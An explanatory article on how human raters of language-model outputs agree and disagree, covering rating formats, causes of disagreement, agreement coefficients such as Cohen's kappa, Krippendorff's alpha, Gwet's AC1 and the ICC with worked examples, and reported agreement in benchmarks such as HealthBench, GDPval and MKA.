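# Agreement among human raters of language-model outputs: variance, consensus, outlying raters and validity

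## How people rate model outputs and why they disagree

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Some of what it writes is easy to check, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Much of it calls for judgement about, for example, whether a summary is clear, whether medical advice is safe enough, or whether the model should have refused the request. Developers and researchers often ask people to make these judgements. Because people differ, several of them usually rate the same output. Agreement is how closely their ratings of the same outputs match.

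A rater, also called an annotator, evaluator or human judge, is a person who scores or compares outputs. An item is one output, or one pair of outputs, that a rater judges at a time. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) also count the instructions and the permitted answers as part of the item. This is useful because changing the question can change the ratings even when the output stays the same.

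### Who rates, in what format, and for what use

Some raters are ordinary users. A visitor to Arena, a public website, types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The only criterion in the instructions in Arena's *How It Works* is how well an answer fits the visitor's own needs.

Hired raters range from crowd workers, who take short jobs online, to people trained for the specific task. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure agreement, reports that novices vary more than experienced raters and that feedback and worked examples make them more consistent. Pay also matters, because a flat rate per item rewards raters for working quickly rather than carefully.

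Some ratings come from domain experts, who are slow and expensive. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, relies on physicians, and its published ratings include 60,896 judgements by 186 of them.

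These projects also differ in what they ask the rater to do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two large collections of ratings. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four raters saw two responses side by side and either declared a tie or chose the better one and noted whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HealthBench, physicians mark whether a response meets each criterion in a written list, called a rubric.

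Scores are fairly easy to convert into choices. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's HelpSteer2 score from the other's, and counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Choices can't be converted into scores, because you can't tell from a choice whether either response was any good. However, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that comparing responses often produces higher agreement than scoring them, because it is mentally easier.

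The most visible use of ratings is to rank models. Arena bases its leaderboards on user votes, as its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, and GDPval reports how often experts preferred a model's work to a human professional's.

Ratings also go into training. A reward model is a second model that learns from human ratings to give any response a number, its reward, and developers then adjust the language model towards responses with high rewards. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the rewards of two responses A and B to the chance that a person prefers A:

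P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is one half, and if A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 0.88. Developers commonly take the majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model, so a pair that split the raters three to one gets the same label as a pair on which all four agreed.

The remaining use of human ratings is to check an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. In the standard procedure, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, several people rate each item, the researcher reduces their ratings to one label, and the judge does well if it often matches that label. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) needed human raters only for this check in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks with many visual files. Three domain experts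 gave pass or fail verdicts on the criteria for each of 50 pieces of work. The researchers compared those verdicts with the judge's, then used the judge to grade the models.

All three uses depend on the reliability and validity of the ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between items rather than from raters or chance, so reliable ratings would come out much the same with another panel of similar raters. Validity is the degree to which ratings reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but as James points out, it does not establish validity, because raters can be consistent with one another while judging the wrong quality.

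### Five raters and six outputs

An invented example illustrates the different kinds of disagreement. Five raters, A to E, score six outputs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Rater | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

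Raters A, B and C are within a point of each other on every output, and their scores fall from left to right. D's scores also fall, but they start lower. D scores the first four outputs exactly two points below A. After that, D's scores are at the bottom of the scale and can't go any lower. D never reverses the order in which A, B or C ranks two outputs.

E's scores follow a different pattern, with output 1 lowest and outputs 4 and 5 highest. E never gives a 1 or a 5. Someone who compared only the averages would notice D, whose average is 1.83, but miss E, whose average of 3.17 is the same as B's and C's.

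The differences a researcher can see depend on the rating format. If the raters only had to choose between outputs 1 and 4, A, B, C and D would choose output 1, E would choose output 4, and D's low scoring would not show. If they had to pass or fail each output, with a score of 3 or higher counting as a pass, D would fail outputs 3 and 4, which A and B would pass, and D's strictness would look like a disagreement about those two outputs.

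### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers have classified the causes of disagreement in several ways. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses Aroyo and Welty's scheme, which traces disagreement to an ambiguous task, an ambiguous input or the rater's attitude. Xu and Jurgens's survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which mostly covers work on human-written text, also divides the causes into data, task and rater, then separates systematic from random causes within each group. For ratings of model outputs, it helps to distinguish slips and inattention, different uses of the scale, ambiguous items or criteria, and different values or professional views. Each has its own remedy, though it is not clear that differences in values or professional views should be remedied.

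A slip is a rating that the same rater would withdraw on a second look. The rater skims, clicks the wrong box or overlooks a false statement in a fluent paragraph. C's 4 for output 1, where A and B gave a 5, could be a slip, but so could either of the 5s. Giving a rater the same item twice tests for slips directly. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Experts contradict themselves too. When pathologists in one study read the same breast biopsy twice, the second reading matched the first in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline diagnosis. The equivalent figure for HealthBench is unknown because no physician there graded the same case twice.

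Raters can also agree about an output and still score it differently, because a 3 may mean "acceptable" to one person and "disappointing" to another. Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score the same items lower than others do, and D's row looks like a clear case. Centrality is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Xu and Jurgens report that lenient scoring is associated with personality traits such as agreeableness, and that fine scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels. Their evidence again comes mostly from human-written text.

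Differences in leniency have little effect on the HealthBench ratings. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. They add that the rating format may partly explain the low figure. A choice between "met" and "not met" leaves a strict physician much less room to differ from a lenient one than a five-point scale would, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to how much leniency matters in a collection like HelpSteer2.

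Raters may disagree because the item is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other plays along and shows a command prompt. Both readings are sensible, and a rater's preference depends on which one the rater had in mind. Other items lack a fact that raters need. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives an example from human-written text, a sentence containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Nobody can tell whether the sentence is hateful without knowing who wrote it. The rating criterion can also be ambiguous. If the instructions do not cover the sentence "Berlin decided ...", one rater can label Berlin a place and another an organisation without either making a mistake.

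HealthBench gives a rough measure of how much this matters. Physicians had separately tagged a subset of its prompts by the kind of uncertainty each contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that raters split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had unclear wording. Medical uncertainty may add little disagreement because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled also agree on how a good answer should handle it. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has another cause or depends on details that a tag for the whole prompt cannot capture.

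Agreement was much higher in the MKA ratings, where pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. MKA's criteria explicitly state the value, tolerance or property that the work must have, which probably explains much of the agreement. But the tasks also differ from HealthBench's in other ways. Experts have less to disagree about when they check whether a spreadsheet contains a given figure than when they judge whether a doctor would have asked another question.

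Some apparent disagreement comes from the demand for a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues separate three layers in the ratings of an item. Let θ* be the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of answers: only Yes, only No, or both. A matrix E holds the chances that a slip turns one set into another, and a matrix F holds the chances that a rater who accepts a given set will pick each single answer from it. The ratings that the researcher sees are then

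O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose that no rater makes a mistake, that 40% accept only Yes, 20% accept only No and 40% accept both, and that everyone who accepts both picks No. The researcher sees 40% Yes and 60% No, although 80% of the raters find Yes acceptable. A panel in which 40% accept only Yes and 60% accept only No would produce the same figures. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot tell such panels apart using only the ratings unless every set of acceptable answers has its own option, such as "Maybe" for raters who accept both. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they find reasonable.

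In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic language in human-written comments, the raters reviewed and classified their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had initially chosen exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

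Finally, two attentive raters can interpret the item and the criterion the same way, use the scale the same way, and still want different things from a response. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of model responses on which raters had clearly disagreed and manually assigned causes to each pair, often more than one. Length was the most common cause, found in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Layout, such as the use of lists or paragraphs, was a cause in 20% and 32%, respectively. Raters also differed over how much technical knowledge to assume, over taste in creative writing, and over whether and how the model should refuse a request. Factual errors and garbled text contributed to disagreement in 14% and 24% of pairs, since one rater may miss an error that another notices, or think it less serious. The researchers conclude that most of these disagreements reflect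 individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters.

That conclusion deserves some caution. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses, whereas the *ToxiREX* raters explained their own choices. When three of the researchers independently labelled a fresh sample of pairs, they agreed only moderately on the causes. The team had also excluded pairs on which raters expressed no more than slight preferences, where a slip could most easily change the choice. They have good evidence that preferences matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about how rare slips are.

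Professionals may disagree more about risk than about taste. HealthBench lists specialisation, risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers correct disagreement caused by inattention, error or unclear guidelines, but record and study disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience.

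To follow that advice, a researcher has to know which kind of disagreement they are looking at, and E's row shows how hard that can be. E may have misread the scale and taken 1 as the best score. Reversed, the row reads 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, which follows A, B and C fairly well until the last output. E may instead have stopped paying attention and clicked near the middle, or understood "good" to mean "short", if the instructions allowed it. E may also be the only specialist on the panel and have found a serious error in output 1. The six scores are consistent with all of these explanations. A second round of ratings would help to rule some of them out, and so would a written reason for each score, which both GDPval and MKA require of their experts.

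## Measuring agreement: the main coefficients and how they mislead

Researchers usually summarise a table of ratings with an agreement coefficient, a single number that equals 1 when the raters agree perfectly. For the five raters and six outputs above, the result ranges from 0.01 to 0.63, depending on which coefficient the researcher uses and whether they keep the scores or convert them to passes and fails.

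### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With 3 or higher again counting as a pass, rater A passes outputs 1 to 4 and rater D passes outputs 1 and 2, so they agree on four of the six outputs, or 0.67. With more than two raters, percent agreement is usually the share of rater pairs that match. Five raters form ten pairs on each output, and 38 of the 60 pairs match, which gives 0.63.

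Part of that 0.63 is unavoidable. When five people choose between pass and fail, the most even split is three to two, which still leaves four of the ten pairs matching, so the figure can't fall below 0.40. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) derives this minimum for panels of any size and shows how irrelevant options inflate agreement when raters tick every label that applies. Raters shown the drawing that can be either a rabbit or a duck may disagree about both animals, but they will agree that every other animal on the list is absent, so a longer list raises agreement. A rubric padded with criteria that no response could fail would have the same effect.

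Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, is for two raters who sort items into categories with no order:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Chance here means that each rater keeps their own pass rate but assigns passes without looking at the items. A passes four outputs in six and D passes two in six, so by chance both would pass an output 22% of the time and both would fail it 22% of the time. P_e is 0.44 and kappa is 0.40. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative kappa means that they agreed less often.

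An older coefficient, Scott's pi, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* compares the two. Scott assumed that both raters have the same underlying pass rate, p, estimated by averaging their observed rates, so that P_e = p² + (1 − p)². For A and D, p is 0.5, P_e is 0.5 and pi is 0.33, compared with a kappa of 0.40. The coefficients differ because D is stricter than A. Cohen's formula uses each rater's own pass rate, which makes the expected agreement lower and the coefficient higher.

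### More raters and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels if every item has the same number of ratings. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. P_o is the share of matching pairs, and P_e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. In the pass-or-fail version of the example, 60% of all ratings are passes, so P_e is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.24.

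Fleiss' kappa drops to 0.01 on the original scores from 1 to 5. Only 13 of the 60 pairs (22%) match exactly, hardly more than the 21% expected by chance. But Fleiss' kappa is meant for unordered categories, so a 4 and a 5 count as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5.

Weighted kappa, for two raters on an ordered scale, gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, the credit falls in proportion to the distance between the scores. With quadratic weights, in the form given in *PrivDev* (2026), the credit for scores s and t is

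w = 1 − ((s − t) / (highest score − lowest score))²

On a five-point scale, quadratic weights give two ratings 0.94 of full credit if they are one point apart and 0.75 if they are two points apart. Raters A and D match exactly only on output 6. Their unweighted kappa is 0.00, their linearly weighted kappa is 0.21 and their quadratically weighted kappa is 0.46. Quadratic weights suit a scale on which a one-point difference hardly matters. They give too much credit if, for example, the difference between a 2 and a 3 determines whether a response is safe to publish.

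Krippendorff's alpha works with unordered categories, ordered scales or numbers, with any number of raters, and with ratings missing. It compares disagreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole table, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference. For categories, the difference is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is often the squared gap. With squared gaps, the five raters have a D_o of 2.27 and a D_e of 3.44, so alpha is 0.34.

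Alpha pools the raters' ratings, as Scott's pi does, so James is mistaken in stating that it is equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort items into categories and no rating is missing. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha's expected disagreement is Scott's multiplied by M/(M − 1), where M is the total number of ratings. For A and D's passes and fails, M is 12 and alpha is 0.39, which is close to their kappa of 0.40 only because the sample is tiny. If the same pattern continued over 600 outputs, kappa would still be 0.40, but alpha would fall to 0.33, the value of Scott's pi.

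### When one label is rare

Two raters label 100 outputs as safe or harmful and agree on 90. In the first version of this example, nearly all the labels are "safe", and in the second, half are. In both versions, each rater calls five outputs harmful that the other calls safe.

| | Both safe | Both harmful | Mismatches | Agreement | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
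| Evenly mixed | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first version each rater calls 95 outputs safe, so P_e is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is negative. In the second version P_e is 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. The same percent agreement gives very different kappas depending on how common each label is, which is known as the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

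Kilem Gwet's AC1 is a response to this problem. It is for unordered categories and any number of raters, and a version with weights, AC2, is for ordered scales. The formula has the same shape as kappa's, but with K categories, and p_k as the share of ratings in category k, the chance term is

P_e = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

With two categories, AC1's chance term is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when the labels are evenly split and shrinks as one category becomes more common. For the mostly safe outputs it is 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89. Gwet objected that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), took a different view in 2002. They held that high reliability is very hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

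Kappa is uninformative when a rater gives every item the same label. If one rater calls everything safe but the other does not, observed agreement and P_e both equal the other rater's share of safe labels, so kappa is 0 however often they agree. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two people checked samples from a pipeline that processes social-media commentary on AI harms and judged most of them correct. If both raters give every item the same label, P_e is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed for all 14 models, when it should have reported the value as undefined.

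Both studies treat the high AC1 as the more accurate figure. That is reasonable for the 14 identical verdicts, but not in general. Two raters who called a random 95% of outputs safe without reading them would agree about 90.5% of the time and have an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the real raters in the first row of the table. Menzner and Leidner note more generally that AC1 can be positive when raters label independently at the same lopsided rate. The real raters each flagged five outputs as harmful but had no flags in common, so a kappa near zero is more informative than a high AC1 for anyone who needs raters to find harmful outputs.

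Kappa can also distinguish between pairs of raters with similar percent agreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges rather than people decided whether answers from medical chatbots advised a laboratory test or a specialist. Nearly all the labels were "no". One pair of judges agreed on 97.58% of answers with a kappa of 0.000, and another agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. The second pair overlapped much more on the few answers labelled "yes".

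The strongest evidence against kappa comes from an experiment in which the right answers were known. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, and built 384 sets of 100 paired judgements from the results. The bars were designed so that people would guess only between the two longest, and two people guessing between two options agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one. The study therefore estimated chance agreement as twice the agreement on wrong answers, and subtracted it from percent agreement to get what it called true reliability. True reliability averaged 0.555, compared with 0.600 for AC1, 0.685 for percent agreement, and about 0.24 for pi, kappa and alpha. Percent agreement was the best predictor of differences in true reliability, explaining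 84% of the variation, against 72% for AC1 and 31% for the other three. When the labels went from evenly split to 99 to 1, average alpha fell from 0.374 to 0.045, although true reliability barely changed.

The experiment shows convincingly that people guess far less than kappa's chance term implies. It is weaker evidence for percent agreement, because Zhao and colleagues' standard is percent agreement with something subtracted, so the two were bound to be closely related. Judging the lengths of bars is also very different from judging how helpful a model's answer is. The two sides also define reliability differently. If reliability depends on stable differences between items, alpha should be low for a set in which 99 out of 100 items are the same, because there is so little difference to detect.

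The choice of coefficient can change which group of raters appears to agree most. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, asked physicians, health equity experts and members of the public to look for bias in medical answers from Med-PaLM 2. They calculated alpha and Randolph's kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. Agreement was generally modest by Randolph's kappa and poor by alpha. The group whose agreement was generally at least as high as the others' was the physicians by Randolph's kappa, but the health equity experts by alpha.

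A rare label can even produce a misleadingly high alpha. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had ten crowd workers mark errors in each of a set of paragraphs, most of them written by models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. Alpha was 0.99 for mathematical errors, yet a second worker marked only 30% of the words that at least one worker had marked as such an error. Dou and colleagues warn that the alpha may be deceptive because 99% of words were unmarked, but that alone should lower alpha. The likelier cause is that they calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results. Most paragraphs probably had no marked mathematical errors, and if the software scored those as perfect agreement, they would have greatly raised the average. Alpha was lowest, at 0.71, for text that strayed from the prompt, but a second worker confirmed 61%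 of the words marked for that error, the highest figure for any error type. Counting how often a second rater confirms a rare label is simple, and it would have exposed the problem in the safe-or-harmful example.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It has no model of guessing. Instead it divides the variation in the scores into parts and reports what share is due to real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum:

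score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how much better or worse than average the output is, the rater effect is how high or low the rater tends to score, and the residual is everything else, including slips and differences of opinion about particular outputs.

An analysis of variance of the example table gives a mean square, a measure of variation, for each part: 4.53 for items, 2.30 for raters and 0.90 for the residual. The first two also contain some residual variation, so the residual has to come out. With n = 6 items and k = 5 raters, the estimated variances are

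items: (4.53 − 0.90) / 5 = 0.73

raters: (2.30 − 0.90) / 6 = 0.23

residual: 0.90

Two versions of the ICC follow:

ICC(2,1) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.23 + 0.90) = 0.39

ICC(3,1) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.90) = 0.45

Researchers often write the same formulas directly in mean squares:

ICC(2,1) = (MS_items − MS_residual) / (MS_items + (k − 1)MS_residual + (k/n)(MS_raters − MS_residual))

ICC(3,1) = (MS_items − MS_residual) / (MS_items + (k − 1)MS_residual)

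ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, meaning whether raters give the same scores. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, meaning whether they keep the same order and the same distances between outputs. They differ only in that ICC(2,1) counts rater variance as disagreement, and most of that variance comes from D's severity. If D took another point off every output, even where that meant a score of 0, ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.39 to 0.28, while ICC(3,1) would stay at 0.45. The 1 in both names means that they describe a single rater's score, which is less reliable than an average over the panel.

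Absolute agreement matters when different outputs go to different raters, or when a fixed score decides whether an output passes. An output scored by D would then be at a disadvantage. If the same five people score everything and the aim is only to rank the outputs, consistency is enough, because D's strictness affects all the outputs about equally. Researchers can also estimate each rater's severity and correct for it.

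Both figures are low mainly because of E, not D. Without E, ICC(2,1) is 0.70 and ICC(3,1) is 0.86. E tends to give low scores to outputs that the others score highly (the correlation between A and E is −0.54), which adds to the residual and shrinks the differences between the outputs' averages. The larger residual also hides D's strictness from the F-test that Liljequist and colleagues recommend for checking rater effects, which divides the rater mean square by the residual mean square. For the full panel the ratio is 2.56, below the 2.87 needed for significance at the 5% level. Without E it is 11.1, above any usual cut-off. A researcher who relied on the test with all five raters might conclude that none of them was especially strict.

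A one-way version, ICC(1,1), is for studies in which each item has a different set of raters, so the rater effect can't be separated from the residual. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three versions when the data allow it. If the three values are close, the raters score at similar levels. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the one-way version is misleading and the results should include the other two. In the example, the one-way ICC is 0.375.

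Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for any of these. Pearson's correlation between A and D is 0.91, even though D's scores are much lower. As James notes, two raters can be perfectly correlated and still differ by a constant amount. Correlation also ignores differences in spread, so a rater who used only 2 and 3 could correlate perfectly with one who used only 1 and 5. It is a fair measure of whether two raters see the same pattern, but it doesn't show whether a 4 from one means the same as a 4 from the other.

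### When the outputs are all of similar quality

Because the ICC is a share of the total variation, it depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose the panel had scored only outputs 1, 2 and 3, which A, B and C all consider good. The residual mean square would fall from 0.90 to 0.30, so apart from differences in how high each rater scores on average, the raters disagree less about these outputs than about the full set. Yet ICC(3,1) would drop from 0.45 to 0.10, and ICC(2,1) from 0.39 to 0.03, because the three outputs' average scores (3.8, 4.0 and 3.4) differ so little.

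Statisticians call this restriction of range. It is similar to the prevalence problem but affects numerical ratings, and switching to another standard coefficient often doesn't help. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated a system's extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions. Where their ratings were concentrated in one category, weighted kappa was low and unstable, and Pearson's correlation was also affected, though less. On another measure, where the values were well spread, linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 and the correlation was 0.86.

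Restriction of range matters when researchers compare coefficients across sets of outputs. The same raters will tend to have a lower ICC when they judge answers from one strong model than when they judge a mixture of strong and weak models, even if they are equally careful both times. A low ICC on the first set shows that single ratings don't reliably distinguish those answers, but it doesn't show that the raters are bad at their job. The spread of scores on each item, or the residual variance, gives a better idea of how much the raters disagree.

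### Confidence intervals and verbal labels

All these figures are estimates from a sample of items, and estimates from small samples are very uncertain. With only six example outputs, the standard 95% confidence interval for the ICC(3,1) of 0.45 runs from about 0.10 to 0.86. With 100 outputs, the interval for the kappa of 0.80 in the evenly mixed example runs from about 0.68 to 0.92.

Rare labels make the coefficients more misleading. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes three evaluators who classified 57 medical trials (human-written material) by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Almost all the answers were "individuals". Kappa was 0.042, with an interval from −1 to 1, so it carried no information. AC1 was 0.881, with an interval from 0.725 to 1. The paper gives the observed agreement as 0.842, which is puzzling because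 AC1 corrects for chance and so can't exceed the observed agreement it is calculated from. The 0.842 fits the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, 48 of 57. The share of matching pairs would then be about 0.89. "Percent agreement" can mean either share, so a paper with three or more raters needs to state which one it reports.

Pfohl and colleagues estimated intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the coefficient on many random resamples of the data. The method failed for some of their agreement coefficients because the labels were so unbalanced. If a resample contains no rare labels, kappa or alpha is undefined.

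Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The most common scale, Landis and Koch's, calls a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. For the two pairs of raters who each agreed on 90 outputs out of 100, the scale labels the first pair's agreement "poor" and the second's "substantial", though the interval for the second pair extends well into "almost perfect".

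The labels also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's scale to AC1, which tends to be higher on unbalanced data. The ICC has several scales of its own. The example's ICC(3,1) of 0.45 is poor by Koo and Li's guideline, which appears in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* and labels anything below 0.5 poor. The same value is fair by the scale in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, in which four people appraised clinical guidelines.

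A more defensible threshold is based on how much error the study can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, averaged three experts' time measurements from videos to make a reference set of 300 values. They then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of systematic and random error to see how much agreement each combination would produce. A researcher can do the same for ratings of model outputs, for example by finding how much random error would reverse the ranking of two models and what ICC corresponds to it. The answer will differ from study to study, so a universal scale will not suit them all.

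### Choosing a coefficient

The choice depends mainly on the type of rating and on who rated what.

| Design | Coefficient | What counts as chance or error |
|---|---|---|
| The same two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's κ | Each rater keeps their own rate for each category but ignores the item |
| Several raters per item, equal numbers, unordered categories | Fleiss' κ | All raters share one set of rates and ignore the item |
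| The same two raters, ordered scale | Weighted κ | As for Cohen's κ, with partial credit for near misses |
| Missing ratings, or raters who each cover some of the items | Krippendorff's α | Two ratings drawn at random from the whole table |
| One category far more common than the rest | AC1, or AC2 for an ordered scale, next to κ or α | A chance term that shrinks as one category takes over |
| Numerical scores, same raters throughout | ICC(2,1) for equal scores, ICC(3,1) for equal order and distances | Residual variation, plus differences in raters' levels for ICC(2,1) |
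| Numerical scores, different raters for each item | ICC(1,1) | All variation within an item |

When raters choose between two responses, kappa can depend on how the researcher codes their choices. Suppose that two raters compare models X and Y on 100 prompts. Both prefer X on 90 prompts, and they disagree on the other ten, each choosing Y on five. Coding the choices as "X" or "Y" gives heavily skewed labels, as in the example of mostly safe outputs, and kappa is −0.05. This shows that, beyond a general preference for X, the raters had no common view of which prompts Y handled better. If X was on the left for half of each group of prompts, coding the same choices as "left" or "right" gives evenly divided labels, and kappa is 0.80. This shows that the raters were responding to the content of the responses rather than choosing sides at random. If a paper reports kappa without stating the coding,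 readers can't tell which kind of agreement it measures.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before they see the results, and to report it alongside percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other coefficient. A researcher who chooses afterwards can easily calculate several and publish the highest. No coefficient can be calculated when each item has only one vote, as is normally the case on Arena, where visitors write their own prompts.

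## How much raters agree in practice, by task, format and expertise

The first papers on training language models from human preferences reported moderate agreement. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that researchers comparing the same pairs of summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time and with hired raters about 77%. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 73% agreement among the raters who supplied the training data and 77% among a separate group. Bai and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on Anthropic's assistant, agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 and 63% to about 0.26. Many later papers gave no figure. *Expert Evaluation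 and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the method sections of most major papers on this kind of training.

### Expert panels on large benchmarks

Professionals don't agree much more often than those early raters did, unless their criteria are very explicit. The table lists HealthBench, GDPval and MKA alongside two smaller panels. In Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden's *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry judged answers from ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored responses from language models.

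| Source | Raters | Items | Rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 HealthBench cases | Criterion met or not met | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Three professionals per comparison | Work on 220 GDPval tasks | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| Singh and colleagues | Three professionals | 50 pieces of work from MKA | Pass or fail on each criterion | 99.8% of rater pairs, Fleiss' κ 0.996 |
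| Granqvist and colleagues | Five researchers | 30 answers | One of three labels on four dimensions | Fleiss' κ 0.54 overall, 0.12 to 0.63 by dimension |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Nine people | 300 responses | Numerical scores | Mean correlation 0.967, ICC(2,k) 0.996 |

Chance could account for much of the agreement reported in HealthBench. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Since nearly every case had two physicians, the kappa is about 0.36. GDPval's 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if there are no ties and each side wins half the time. HealthBench's physicians therefore probably have lower chance-corrected agreement than GDPval's panel, despite their higher raw agreement.

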